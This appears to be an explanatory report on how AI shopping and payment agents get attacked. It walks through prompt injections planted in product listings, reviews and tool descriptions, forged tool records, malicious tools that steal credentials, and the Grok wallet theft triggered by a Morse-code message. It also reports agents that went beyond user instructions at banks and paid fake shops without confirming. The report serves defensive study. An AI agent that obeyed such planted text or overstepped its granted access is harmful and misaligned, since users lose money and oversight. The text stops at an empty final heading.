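# Security of AI agents that buy and pay, and the monitoring of their tool calls

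## What happens when an AI agent buys something?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by acting on other software, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. In agentic commerce the goal is a purchase, and the agent chooses, orders or pays on a user's behalf. The user might type one sentence and see nothing more until the order confirmation, while the agent searches a catalogue, reads product pages, fills a cart and sends money.

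The model only produces text. It acts by writing a tool call, a structured request for outside software to do something, such as search a catalogue or send a payment. The software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. An agent's trace is the ordered record of its tool calls, with their arguments and results.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. The agent's software reads that list, sends calls to the server and passes the results to the model, so whoever runs the server writes part of what the model reads. The card networks adopted MCP early. Payments Dive reported in 2025 that Visa and Mastercard both had MCP servers, and that Visa's let agents fetch transaction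 data and payment links.

The user's request and the tools' results reach the model as one stream of text, and no marking in it reliably separates instructions from other content. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. When an agent buys something, the counterparty is the seller or service on the other side of the transaction, and the payment rail is the system that moves the money, such as a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a stablecoin ledger.

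### One purchase, call by call

Suppose the office manager of a small firm tells the firm's agent to reorder printer toner for at most $120. The firm has given the agent a shopping search tool, a browser and access to the company card, and nobody will review the order before it goes through. The purchase takes five tool calls.

The first is a search. The agent sends the printer's model number and the word "toner", and gets back a page of titles, prices and star ratings. Sellers wrote the titles, and customers, or people posing as customers, left the ratings. The search company decided the order of the results and may have sold the top places.

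Next the agent opens a listing. The seller wrote the description and can change it at any time, even after the listing has gathered good reviews. Strangers wrote the reviews and the answers to buyers' questions. The marketplace controls the rest of the page and can add third-party advertisements. The page can also contain text hidden from people, such as white letters on a white background, which an agent that works from the page's code reads like any other text.

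The third call puts one cartridge in the cart. The store's software returns the contents and a total of, say, $115 ($104 for the toner and $11 for shipping and tax). Only the store supplies this text, and it can alter it by ticking a subscription box in advance or raising the delivery charge. A program can check the total against the firm's $120 limit, but it can't check whether the cartridge fits the printer by comparing two numbers.

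Then the agent fetches a payment method. The wallet provider returns a card credential and perhaps a label such as "company card". An outsider could alter that response only by breaking into the wallet account or the server that runs the tool. But the listing and its reviews are still in the model's context, and anything planted there can affect which card the agent requests and how it uses that card.

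In the last call, the agent submits the card credential, the amount and the delivery address at the store's checkout. The store returns a receipt that it wrote itself. The card's issuer has approved the payment, but this shows little more than that the card was good for $115. Over the whole purchase, the firm wrote one sentence of the text the agent read, and sellers wrote much of the rest.

### Which payments can come back

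The toner firm paid by card, which makes a mistaken purchase easier to undo. The store's payment processor sends a request over the card network to the bank that issued the card, and that bank approves or declines it. If the cardholder later disputes the payment, the bank can reverse it through a chargeback. Card purchases made by agents use the same process. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026, Visa was to handle chargebacks, refunds and fraud detection, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

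In a bank transfer, the payer instructs their bank, which approves the payment and sends the money to the seller's account. An instant transfer arrives within seconds and is normally final. The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient usually has to agree. A direct debit, in which the seller collects the money from the payer's account, is easier to reverse because the payer's bank can return an unauthorised one within a set period.

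A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Whoever holds the wallet's private key approves a payment by signing it. The computers that keep the ledger check the signature and the balance, but they have no information about what is being bought. Once the ledger has recorded the payment, no bank can reverse it, and a refund is a new payment that the seller chooses to make. Some issuers can freeze tokens at a given address, which may stop a thief from spending them but does not by itself return them to the buyer.

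If the agent pays by card, the firm has weeks to notice that the cartridge is wrong and complain, but if it pays in stablecoin, checks only help if they run before the agent signs the payment.

### What agents were buying by December 2026

The most detailed public count of agent orders comes from Forter, a fraud-prevention firm that screens orders for online stores. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026), named for the weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, counts only orders that an agent placed, not those from shoppers who clicked through from a chatbot and paid themselves.

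| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23–29 November 2026 | Average order, September–November | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Store's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Store's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | Commerce protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Store's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Store's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Commerce protocol |

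Over the 90 days to 29 November, 46% of these orders cost between $50 and $200, so the toner order would be typical. Only 4% exceeded $1,000. Travel bookings averaged $509 and food deliveries $119.

Orders placed by AI agents have grown very fast from almost nothing. Forter recorded 197 times as many agent orders in the last days of November as in the 2025 peak season. But *美国黑五消费*, from the Chinese business newsletter 25号观察 (2026), puts agents' share in Forter's data at only 0.4% of online orders and 0.2% of their value. These shares seem inconsistent with Forter's averages for the season, which were $218 for an agent's order and $98 for a direct purchase, because larger orders should make up a greater share of the value than of the number of orders. The two shares were probably calculated on different bases or for different periods.

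*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Stripe, the payment processor that runs the Link wallet Muse uses, recorded $20 million in agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025, which would put the agents' share even smaller, at about 0.05%. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said that people who try it seem to come back. Distrust may be limiting its use as much as novelty. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

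Muse, Meta's AI agent and the market leader, dates from September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app and asks for approval before it buys anything. Stripe says Muse can pay with the user's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link; elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. Each purchase needs its own approval even when the user has connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), which cites Meta. A separate component, Sentinel, allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives acknowledged that referring actions to the user works less well when people must approve every small thing, because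 they start to approve by reflex.

OpenAI followed on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, at first only for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the store sees the real card. There are also smaller products, such as PayBox, a wallet for users of Claude and ChatGPT that the payments company MoonPay unveiled in July, as Roberts (2026) reported in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*.

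So in Muse and ChatGPT Wallet, a person must still approve the toner purchase between the fourth call and the fifth. That person would probably notice a $400 total or ink instead of toner. OpenAI's approval screen shows the items, total and card, but not the listing text that led the agent to choose this cartridge over another. The companies also intend to make approval optional. Under the June plan for Visa cards in ChatGPT, users would choose spending caps, approval thresholds and permitted merchants, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within similar limits. A firm that builds its own agent can already leave out the approval step.

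Some sellers do not let AI agents buy from them. Constantin notes that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform, and that United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

Instant Checkout, the best-known AI shopping product of 2025, let users buy inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched it in September of that year. Users had to agree to each step, according to Fortune (2025), and VentureBeat reported that its payment tokens worked only for specific merchants and amounts. Walmart put about 200,000 products on it from November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers there completed purchases at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site, and that Walmart had left by March 2026. By then, OpenAI was phasing the product out in favour of checkouts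 that merchants control.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, the technical standard beneath Instant Checkout, has apparently outlived it, since Forter still lists ChatGPT as buying through the protocol. Under such a protocol the store gives the agent direct access to its checkout, and some payment protocols add a mandate, a signed record of what the user has authorised. Most agent orders now go through store pages instead, whose share of the agent orders Forter saw rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Muse accounts for much of that rise, although *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an analysis of Muse's code found three checkout modes, one of which sends orders from Shopify stores over Google's rival protocol. Any safeguard that works only inside a commerce protocol therefore misses about four in five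 of the agent orders Forter sees.

### What differs from ordinary online fraud

In ordinary card fraud, a thief uses someone else's credential, so stores and banks try to verify that the buyer is who they claim to be. They check the security code, the billing address and the device, or send a passcode to the cardholder's phone.

This kind of fraud is still possible with agents. Fraud specialists told Payments Dive that a criminal can trick a shopper into giving up access to an agent and the cards stored in it, load a stolen card into an agent and have it buy quickly, or run a fake agent that imitates a real one. Identity checks remain the right defense against all three.

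Identity checks and spending limits do not help if a planted line in a listing steers the firm's agent to a $118 cartridge that does not fit the printer. The card credential is genuine, the wallet issued it to the agent presenting it, the amount is under the limit, and the parcel is going to the firm's own address. Every identity check correctly passes, because nobody has impersonated anyone. Donald Kossmann, chief technology officer of the dispute-handling company Chargebacks911, told Help Net Security (*As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk*) that with such agents "the risk shifts from credential theft to intent drift", meaning that an agent can stay within its permissions and still produce a result the user would not accept. Kossmann's company earns its money from payment disputes, but the card networks see the same problem. Visa executive Jack Forestell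 told Fortune (2026) about cases where the customer's intent and the merchant's processing were both in order and "something happened in the middle". Visa was changing its tokens and the data it collects to deal with such cases.

Existing filters can also block legitimate purchases. An agent that drives a store's pages looks much like the automated buyers that stores have long tried to block, and OpenAI warns that fraud systems may decline legitimate agent purchases. OpenAI's tokens work with existing checkouts (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*), but the risk software in front of those checkouts may still refuse them. Such a filter can reject an order for the toner the firm wanted because a machine placed it. If the store lets agents through, it will also accept an order for a cartridge that does not fit.

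## How can a seller or a web page make an agent buy the wrong thing?

An agent can buy a cartridge that does not fit even when no one is trying to fool it. AI agents failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on errands such as buying a television or a laptop (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). A bad purchase is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. To show that a doctored page caused the mistake, an experiment has to compare what an agent buys from that page with what it buys from an unaltered one.

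A seller can try to get the toner firm's money in three ways. It can plant an instruction in the listing that tells any AI reading it to choose this cartridge. It can lie, for example by adding the firm's printer to the list of models the cartridge fits. Or it can keep every word true and pay for the top place in the results, obtain a badge, or put the number of pages per cartridge on a second screen that the agent may never open. Software that screens what an agent reads mostly looks for commands, and only the first method uses one.

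### Planted instructions

Language models are trained to follow instructions in the text they receive. Developers also train them to rank the user's request above anything from a web page, but no separate program enforces that ranking, and a model sometimes follows the page instead. OpenAI explains in its account of securing its Atlas browser that attackers no longer have to phish a person or find a flaw in the browser's code, because they can target the agent that operates the browser.

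An attacker can plant text that doesn't read like a command. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which contestants attacked agents through the material that the agents' tools returned. In one scenario, a user asked for a particular coffee on Amazon. The attacker disguised the injection as a developer's note about a technical fault on the page, which gave the agent an apparently practical reason to choose a three-pack over the single pack. The agent still kept to the user's request. In another scenario, the user wanted help writing a product review, and the attacker put the injection in the comment field of an existing review.

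An attack in this competition counted only if the agent made the harmful tool call and did not reveal it in its reply to the user. If an agent had ordered the three-pack and told the user why, the judges would have scored the attack as a failure, even though the agent would still have bought too much coffee.

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, has a shopping test with a different rule. The test adds one malicious review that recommends a specific rival product, and leaves the original product and its genuine reviews in place. The attack succeeds only if the agent buys that rival. A separate score records whether the task broke down, and buying the rival does not by itself count as a breakdown. That seems right, because a diverted order looks just like a successful one. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) argues that planted product text can also sway purchases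 that carry signed mandates under Google's payment protocol.

A filter has a fair chance of catching planted instructions, because an honest seller has no reason to put commands to an AI in a toner listing. Anthropic runs such filters, which it calls probes, in many of its products. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag content that looks like an injected instruction.

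Some attacks contain much less for such a filter to detect. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes one that uses forged records. Tool results reach the model as text in a regular format. If an attacker imitates that format in a comment or review, the model can mistake the text for the result of a call it made. In a shopping agent, the forgery might be a price comparison that favors the attacker's cartridge. It would contain no commands, only what looks like data from a trusted tool.

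The researchers demonstrated the attack on three coding agents that ask the user to approve each command. Requiring approval did not stop the attack, because the agents based their explanations to users on the forged record, which made the harmful step look safe. The approval steps in Muse and ChatGPT Wallet probably have the same limit, since a person who sees the right kind of product at a reasonable price has little reason to ask whether any comparison took place.

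### How often planted instructions work

Published attack success rates have dropped within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated attacker combining many techniques known to work succeeded about 1% of the time against its Chrome extension running Claude Opus 4.5. By July 2026, the rate for Claude Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, which cited the model's system card (the safety report published with a model). Anthropic also reported large gains against attacks in coding and computer use, where an agent operates a screen with mouse and keyboard.

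These figures depend heavily on who is attacking and what methods they use. In the table below, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. Where an attacker had 15 attempts, it is the chance that at least one worked.

| Model | Setting | Attack and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
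| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Coding, tool use and computer use | Fixed attacks; no safeguards specific to injection | 0.1% after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Computer use only | Same | 4.1% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, retested September 2026 | Coding, tool use and computer use | Same | 0.4% after 1, 4.8% after 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, September 2026 | Coding, tool use and computer use | Same attacks; public version, which may have safeguards | 9.2% after 15 |
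| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Coding | Attacker trained on the test scenarios; no probes | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Coding | Same attacker; probes on | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |

The fixed attacks come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from its public competitions that had worked across several models, and spread them over 37 scenarios. The harms the benchmark tests include unintended payments. After 15 attempts, the attacks had succeeded against most models from other developers between 24% and 53% of the time.

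In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on this benchmark after 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%. In between, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and had begun to count cases in which a blocking filter hands the request to an older model. Newer attacks probably explain much of the rise, so the low July rate may mean only that nobody had yet written the attacks that later worked.

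The zero for browsers warrants the same caution, because Anthropic developed the attacks for the browser tests in its September card against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then tried them on newer ones. The attacks still succeeded on the newer models without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

For the coding rows, Gray Swan trained an attacker on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each. Without probes, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 scenarios. The probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. Opus 5 was more resistant, with 2.68% of attempts succeeding without probes, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was more resistant still, at 0.3%, so a more capable model is not always more resistant.

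Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That argument is weaker for shopping because Muse and ChatGPT are consumer products. A seller can open an account, test the agent on a private copy of a listing, revise the text until it works, and put only that version on sale.

A seller also doesn't need to fool any particular buyer's agent. If 10,000 agents read a listing and the 0.1% rate for a single attempt held, about ten would obey it. That rate may not hold for listings, because the benchmark tests harms that cannot be undone, such as leaked data or destroyed files. A model may be less likely to resist being steered from one cartridge to another.

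Other 2026 models have also become better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Shopping agents mostly face the second kind of attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported progress for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for fast, repetitive work.

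A model's resistance to injection can also weaken in one area while it improves in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, along with one weakness. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies that weakness as text that users paste in themselves. If an office manager pastes a toner seller's emailed quote into the chat, the model has some reason to treat the seller's words as the manager's own.

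### Claims that are false or slanted

A seller can still lie about a product to an agent that has become better at resisting planted instructions. To choose between printer cartridges, an agent needs to know what they fit, how many pages they print and what they cost, and the seller supplies most of those facts. The agent can judge whether a claim is plausible or look for a second source, but it can't tell a false list of compatible printers from a true one using the listing alone. Neither can a text filter, unless it checks the list against the printer maker's own compatibility table.

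Slanted claims can also lead an agent to overpay, even when it can see cheaper goods. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, includes a shopping test that scores how close the agent comes to the lowest price. On clean pages, agents scored close to the maximum. With persuasive claims added to the search results and product pages, and the task unchanged, they switched to options two to three times as expensive.

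In one run, the agent paid $49.99 for sports clothing after seeing prices of $13.71 and $14.16, so it paid more than three and a half times the lowest price. It had read three planted claims in the search results and four more on the product page, such as that the premium version lasts longer and that athletes prefer it. *AgentLAB* counts these claims as injections, but they read like ordinary advertising copy, so a filter strict enough to remove them would also remove much of the text in every online shop.

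The largest recent test of whether agents fall for a plain falsehood is *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026). Nine models made 6,156 Christmas shopping runs and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of them. Claude Opus never bought it. If the runs were split evenly, the other eight models would have bought it about 42% of the time on average. The Opus result shows that a model can reject an obviously bad offer without any filter. The test doesn't show how Opus would handle a less obvious falsehood, such as a wrong entry in a list of compatible printers.

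A scammer can also fake an entire shop. In 2025 the security company Guardio tested Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity that can click, fill in forms and buy. Guardio used Lovable, an AI tool that builds apps from a description, to make a fake Walmart shop in seconds. The shop had plenty of visible signs that it was not genuine. When told to buy an Apple Watch there, Comet put the watch in the cart, filled in the user's personal and financial details and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation, according to Tom's Guide's *AI browsers can’t tell legitimate websites from malicious ones*.

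Guardio repeated the test, and Comet refused in some runs, as Tom's Guide and iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* both noted. The test shows that an agent of that period could pay a fake shop, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often one would. The researchers also sent Comet to the fake shop, so it had no chance to choose a real one. Guardio sells protection against scams, which gave it a reason to publicise the runs that went wrong.

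Guardio also hid instructions in a page that imitated a CAPTCHA, and Comet followed them and downloaded a file. A filter could in principle have caught that text. The fake Walmart shop contained no hidden instructions, only product names, prices and a checkout form. The evidence that such a shop is fake is mostly outside its text, in the web address, the age of the domain and the name of whoever receives the money.

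More than a year later, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported just before Black Friday that scammers were using AI to copy real shops, and that shopping agents still often could not tell the difference. A writer for Tom's Guide lost an order to a fake shop that ChatGPT had recommended, and found out only when the real company had no record of the purchase. The writer calls this largely a web problem, not an AI problem, which is fair because the same copies fool people. But a person may hesitate over an odd web address, and an agent that pays within moments leaves no time for that.

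### Position, badges and effort

Even if every listing is honest, its place on the page can change what an agent buys. The most careful evidence comes from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), by Amine Allouah and colleagues. They built ACES, a mock online shop that they fully control, and paired it with an agent that can read both text and images of the page. Each run randomizes the order of the products and their prices, ratings and labels. Suppose the agent picks a given cartridge in 30% of the runs where it appears at the top and 15% of those where it appears at the bottom. Because its position was random, the cartridge's own merits cannot explain the gap.

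A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents chose it, but the favoured positions differed between models from different developers and between versions of the same model. The bias persisted when agents received plain text with no page layout, so the look of the page cannot be the whole cause. A sponsored label made agents less likely to choose a product, and an endorsement from the marketplace made them more likely to. Agents also differed sharply in how much weight they gave to price and ratings.

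It is partly sensible for an agent to favour products that rank highly or carry an endorsement. Search engines put relevant results first, marketplaces usually have grounds for an endorsement, and a model trained on human writing will have learned both facts. But a seller can often buy a higher position and can work towards a badge, and neither ensures that a cartridge fits the buyer's printer. A filter for malicious text can't prevent this kind of mistake because the text involved isn't malicious.

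*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft Research, simulates a market in which both customers and businesses have agents. The customers' agents search the market, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The main experiments used up to 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which were restaurants and home-improvement contractors. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model tended to take the first offer that arrived, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as a good offer.

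The Microsoft team also let some sellers cheat by inventing credentials, faking popularity or planting instructions for the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all three. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the seller that planted instructions. The two open models also paid more to sellers that only invented credentials or popularity. Every model, even Claude Sonnet 4, showed the preference for early offers.

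An agent may also choose the wrong product when checking the details takes effort. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. Agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and the researchers attached an artificial cost to inspecting product details. For toner, the unit price is the price per printed page, so a $60 cartridge that prints 1,000 pages is a worse buy than a $104 one that prints 3,000. A seller can hide this difference without lying by leaving the page count off the results screen. Real agents also have a reason to skip the details, since each extra page they open takes time and computing power.

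The buyer's software can reduce these effects without having to detect manipulation. It can shuffle the search results before the model reads them, which spreads the benefit of the top place across all sellers. It can wait for several offers before letting the agent accept one. It can also calculate the cost per page with a few lines of ordinary code, provided it opens every listing to get the figures. Badges are harder to deal with, because an agent that ignored them would also lose real information.

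We can't tell from these experiments how much money such effects cost buyers. A mock shop usually lacks much of what protects people in a real one, such as a familiar brand, a record of past orders or a marketplace that expels dishonest sellers. But it also lacks sellers who have months to experiment. The experiments cover a narrow range of goods, and a bias found with restaurant meals may be weaker for toner, where the part number mostly determines which product to buy.

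The models have changed as well. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o were already old when Muse appeared, and even the September results are for a model, Fable 5.1, that now has a successor. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the successor's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* on 11 November. Newer models are clearly harder to hijack, but it is less clear that they are harder to steer by page layout. The McGill results, revised in October 2026, suggest that at least some of that weakness remains.

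Sellers can tailor their listings to buying agents. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller its own AI agent, which made small changes to a product's description to suit the buying agents' preferences, and the product's market share rose significantly. They also found that a model update could change which products sold, so a seller who had tailored a listing to one version might have to redo it for the next.

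## How can an agent's payment tools be misused?

The toner firm's agent can pick the right cartridge at a fair price and still lose the firm's money when it pays. It might pay the $115 twice or send it to a thief. The cause may be the seller, the user, an outsider who tampers with something the agent relies on, a criminal who runs their own agent, or a software error. A bank statement rarely shows which of these it was. A second $115 charge looks the same whether the store was dishonest or a network reply was lost, but the two causes call for different safeguards.

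### Outsiders who redirect the payment

An attacker can redirect a bank transfer more easily than a card payment because the agent enters the destination account itself. When the firm pays by card, the store's arrangement with its payment processor determines who receives the money. Suppose the firm buys toner on account and the agent pays the supplier's invoice each month. An attacker poses as the supplier and emails the firm to say that the supplier has changed banks. The agent finds the message while looking for the invoice and copies the new account number into its payment call. The bank sends the money because the instruction is valid and comes from the right customer.

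Criminals have long tricked accounts departments by emailing them false bank details for a supplier. A careful clerk phones the supplier before changing the details, but an agent does so only if someone has built in that step. It is safer to keep account numbers in a list that the agent can't edit, and to have the payment tool accept a supplier's name instead of a number, so that an email can't change where a supplier's payment goes.

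Stablecoin payments are more exposed, because a wallet address is a long string of characters with no name attached. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes x402, a payment protocol in which an online service answers a request with the amount due and the address to pay. Anyone who can alter that answer can choose who gets paid.

In May 2026, an attacker took tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, by getting Grok to write the payment order. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from public posts. Bankr, a crypto service, runs a bot that carries out wallet commands people write on X. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet.

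According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, an attacker reportedly widened what Grok's wallet was allowed to do by sending it a membership token. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok publicly replied with a plain-English order for Bankr's bot to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address, which the bot did.

The fault was that Bankr's software accepted a chatbot's reply as authorization to pay. Grok only translated a message, and nobody stole a key. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but that a rewrite had removed the block. A list of approved recipients would also have stopped the transfer, regardless of how the bot interpreted the post.

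An outsider can also add an item to an order without changing the payee. The security company Palo Alto Networks describes a discount-code website with hidden instructions for a visiting agent to add a $100 gift card to the cart and email it to the attacker. If the approval screen shows only a total, the user may mistake the extra charge for tax and fees. This scenario is a forecast, which the company's staff drafted with the help of language models. The toner firm's $120 limit would block the resulting $215 order, but a $5 gift card would get through.

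### Tools that steal credentials

An attacker can also plant an instruction in a tool's description. Suppose the firm installs a free currency converter from a public directory, and its description includes an instruction to submit the card details before every purchase "to check the exchange rate". If the model complies, it sends the card number outside the firm in what looks like a routine call.

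The tool's code can do the same damage without influencing the model. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that an installed tool runs with the agent's access to the computer's files. A currency converter can open the file where the agent's software stores passwords and keys, send the contents to an attacker and still return a correct exchange rate. The agent's trace would then show one ordinary call to the converter.

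An attacker can also compromise a tool after the firm has checked it, by breaking into the server that runs it. An attacker who controls the firm's payment server can replace the payee after the agent has filled in every field correctly, so making the model more resistant to prompt injection does not prevent this attack.

Hu and colleagues had language models write malicious tools to find out how hard such tools are to make and detect. With commercial models, each working tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on average. The team also hid malicious code in 5,727 real tools from public directories. Existing scanners, including some designed for agent tools, missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. Scanners that read code can't check a tool that runs on its developer's own server if the code isn't available. The study doesn't show how common these attacks are, because the researchers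 made the malicious tools themselves.

Some thieves may not need a malicious tool, because they can reach the agent directly. Notebookcheck reports a security researcher's warning that many users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, have made it accessible to anyone on the internet. An intruder can then copy the keys to the user's paid AI models and run up charges on the user's card.

### Sellers who keep the money or the card

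A dishonest seller can take the payment and send nothing. Zhang and colleagues list this gap between payment and service among the main unsolved problems of blockchain payments between agents. A buyer who pays by card can at least ask for a chargeback. A seller might also try to charge again under an approval meant for one order, which signed mandates have to prevent.

A fake store can take an agent's payment and then reuse the card details. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes criminals building a shop that attracts agents with prices far below the market. The agent pays with a stored card, and the shop immediately uses the details elsewhere. Visa presents this as a risk and gives no actual case. The shop can reuse the details only if the card number works more than once. Muse can pay with single-use cards, which limit the loss to little more than the price of one order. A firm that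 types its company card number into its own agent doesn't have that protection.

### Users who share too much or dispute honestly made purchases

Some users give an agent far more access than its task requires. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI agents had reached customers' accounts at major US banks. The customers had generally granted access and supplied the login details themselves, but some agents appeared to exceed their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* adds that some agents attempted transactions that broke the banks' policies. A month before the Axios report, a coalition of banks had warned that shopping agents could expose card details, as Revell reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams,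 fraud* (2026).

A bank login is a poor way to let an agent pay one bill. The login usually has no spending limit of its own, and an agent that has it may be able to add a new payee as easily as it can read a balance. Giving agents logins also makes theft harder to spot. A correct password entered by software on an unfamiliar computer used to be a fairly good sign that someone had broken into the account, but now the software may be the customer's own agent.

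Users can also lie about their agent's purchases. Shops already lose a great deal to "friendly fraud", in which a customer disputes a purchase that they really made. Such a customer can now claim that an agent bought the item without permission, which is believable because agents sometimes do. The shop has little evidence against this claim unless someone kept a record of what the user asked for. How often customers use this excuse is unknown.

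### Criminals who run agents against shops

A thief who buys 1,000 stolen card numbers can find out which still work by trying each one on a small purchase. Stores catch much of this card testing because simple scripts submit the same form repeatedly from the same machine. An agent could browse first, choose different goods each time and adapt when the checkout page changes. But running a language model for every attempt would cost more than running a script, so thieves have reason to use agents mainly where scripts no longer work.

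Agents could also make account takeover easier to automate. Criminals try passwords leaked from one site on many others, and when one works they change the delivery address and order with the saved card. Criminals have to adjust a script for each store, but an agent can navigate an account page it has never seen.

Palo Alto Networks describes a hypothetical refund scam in which a marketplace listing contains a hidden instruction to skip the check on returned goods and issue the refund immediately, using a made-up tracking number. The buyer's agent reads the listing when it looks up how to return the item, and requests the refund. The company warns that a criminal group could file 10,000 such returns in an hour. At $100 per item, the refunds would total $1 million. But the group would first need 10,000 paid orders. The requests would also be rejected, whatever the agent had read, if the store's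 server checks with the carrier that a parcel exists before paying.

The evidence that criminals already do these things with agents is weak. Visa measured a 25% rise in malicious purchases started by bots over six months in 2025, and a 40% rise in the United States, but those bots may well have been ordinary scripts. Visa also found over 450% more posts mentioning "AI Agent" in underground forums than in the previous six months. That increase is hard to interpret without the starting number, and interest in agents was growing everywhere.

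The better-documented cases involve criminals using AI to fool people. Visa uncovered a network of fraudulent websites whose chat agents posed as customer support and kept victims from calling their banks. Criminals also send shops AI-made images to support false refund claims. Some use the appeal of agents as bait. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that installs malware. The malware replaces the crypto wallets in a victim's browser with copies that send the passwords to the attackers.

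### Mistakes that nobody intended

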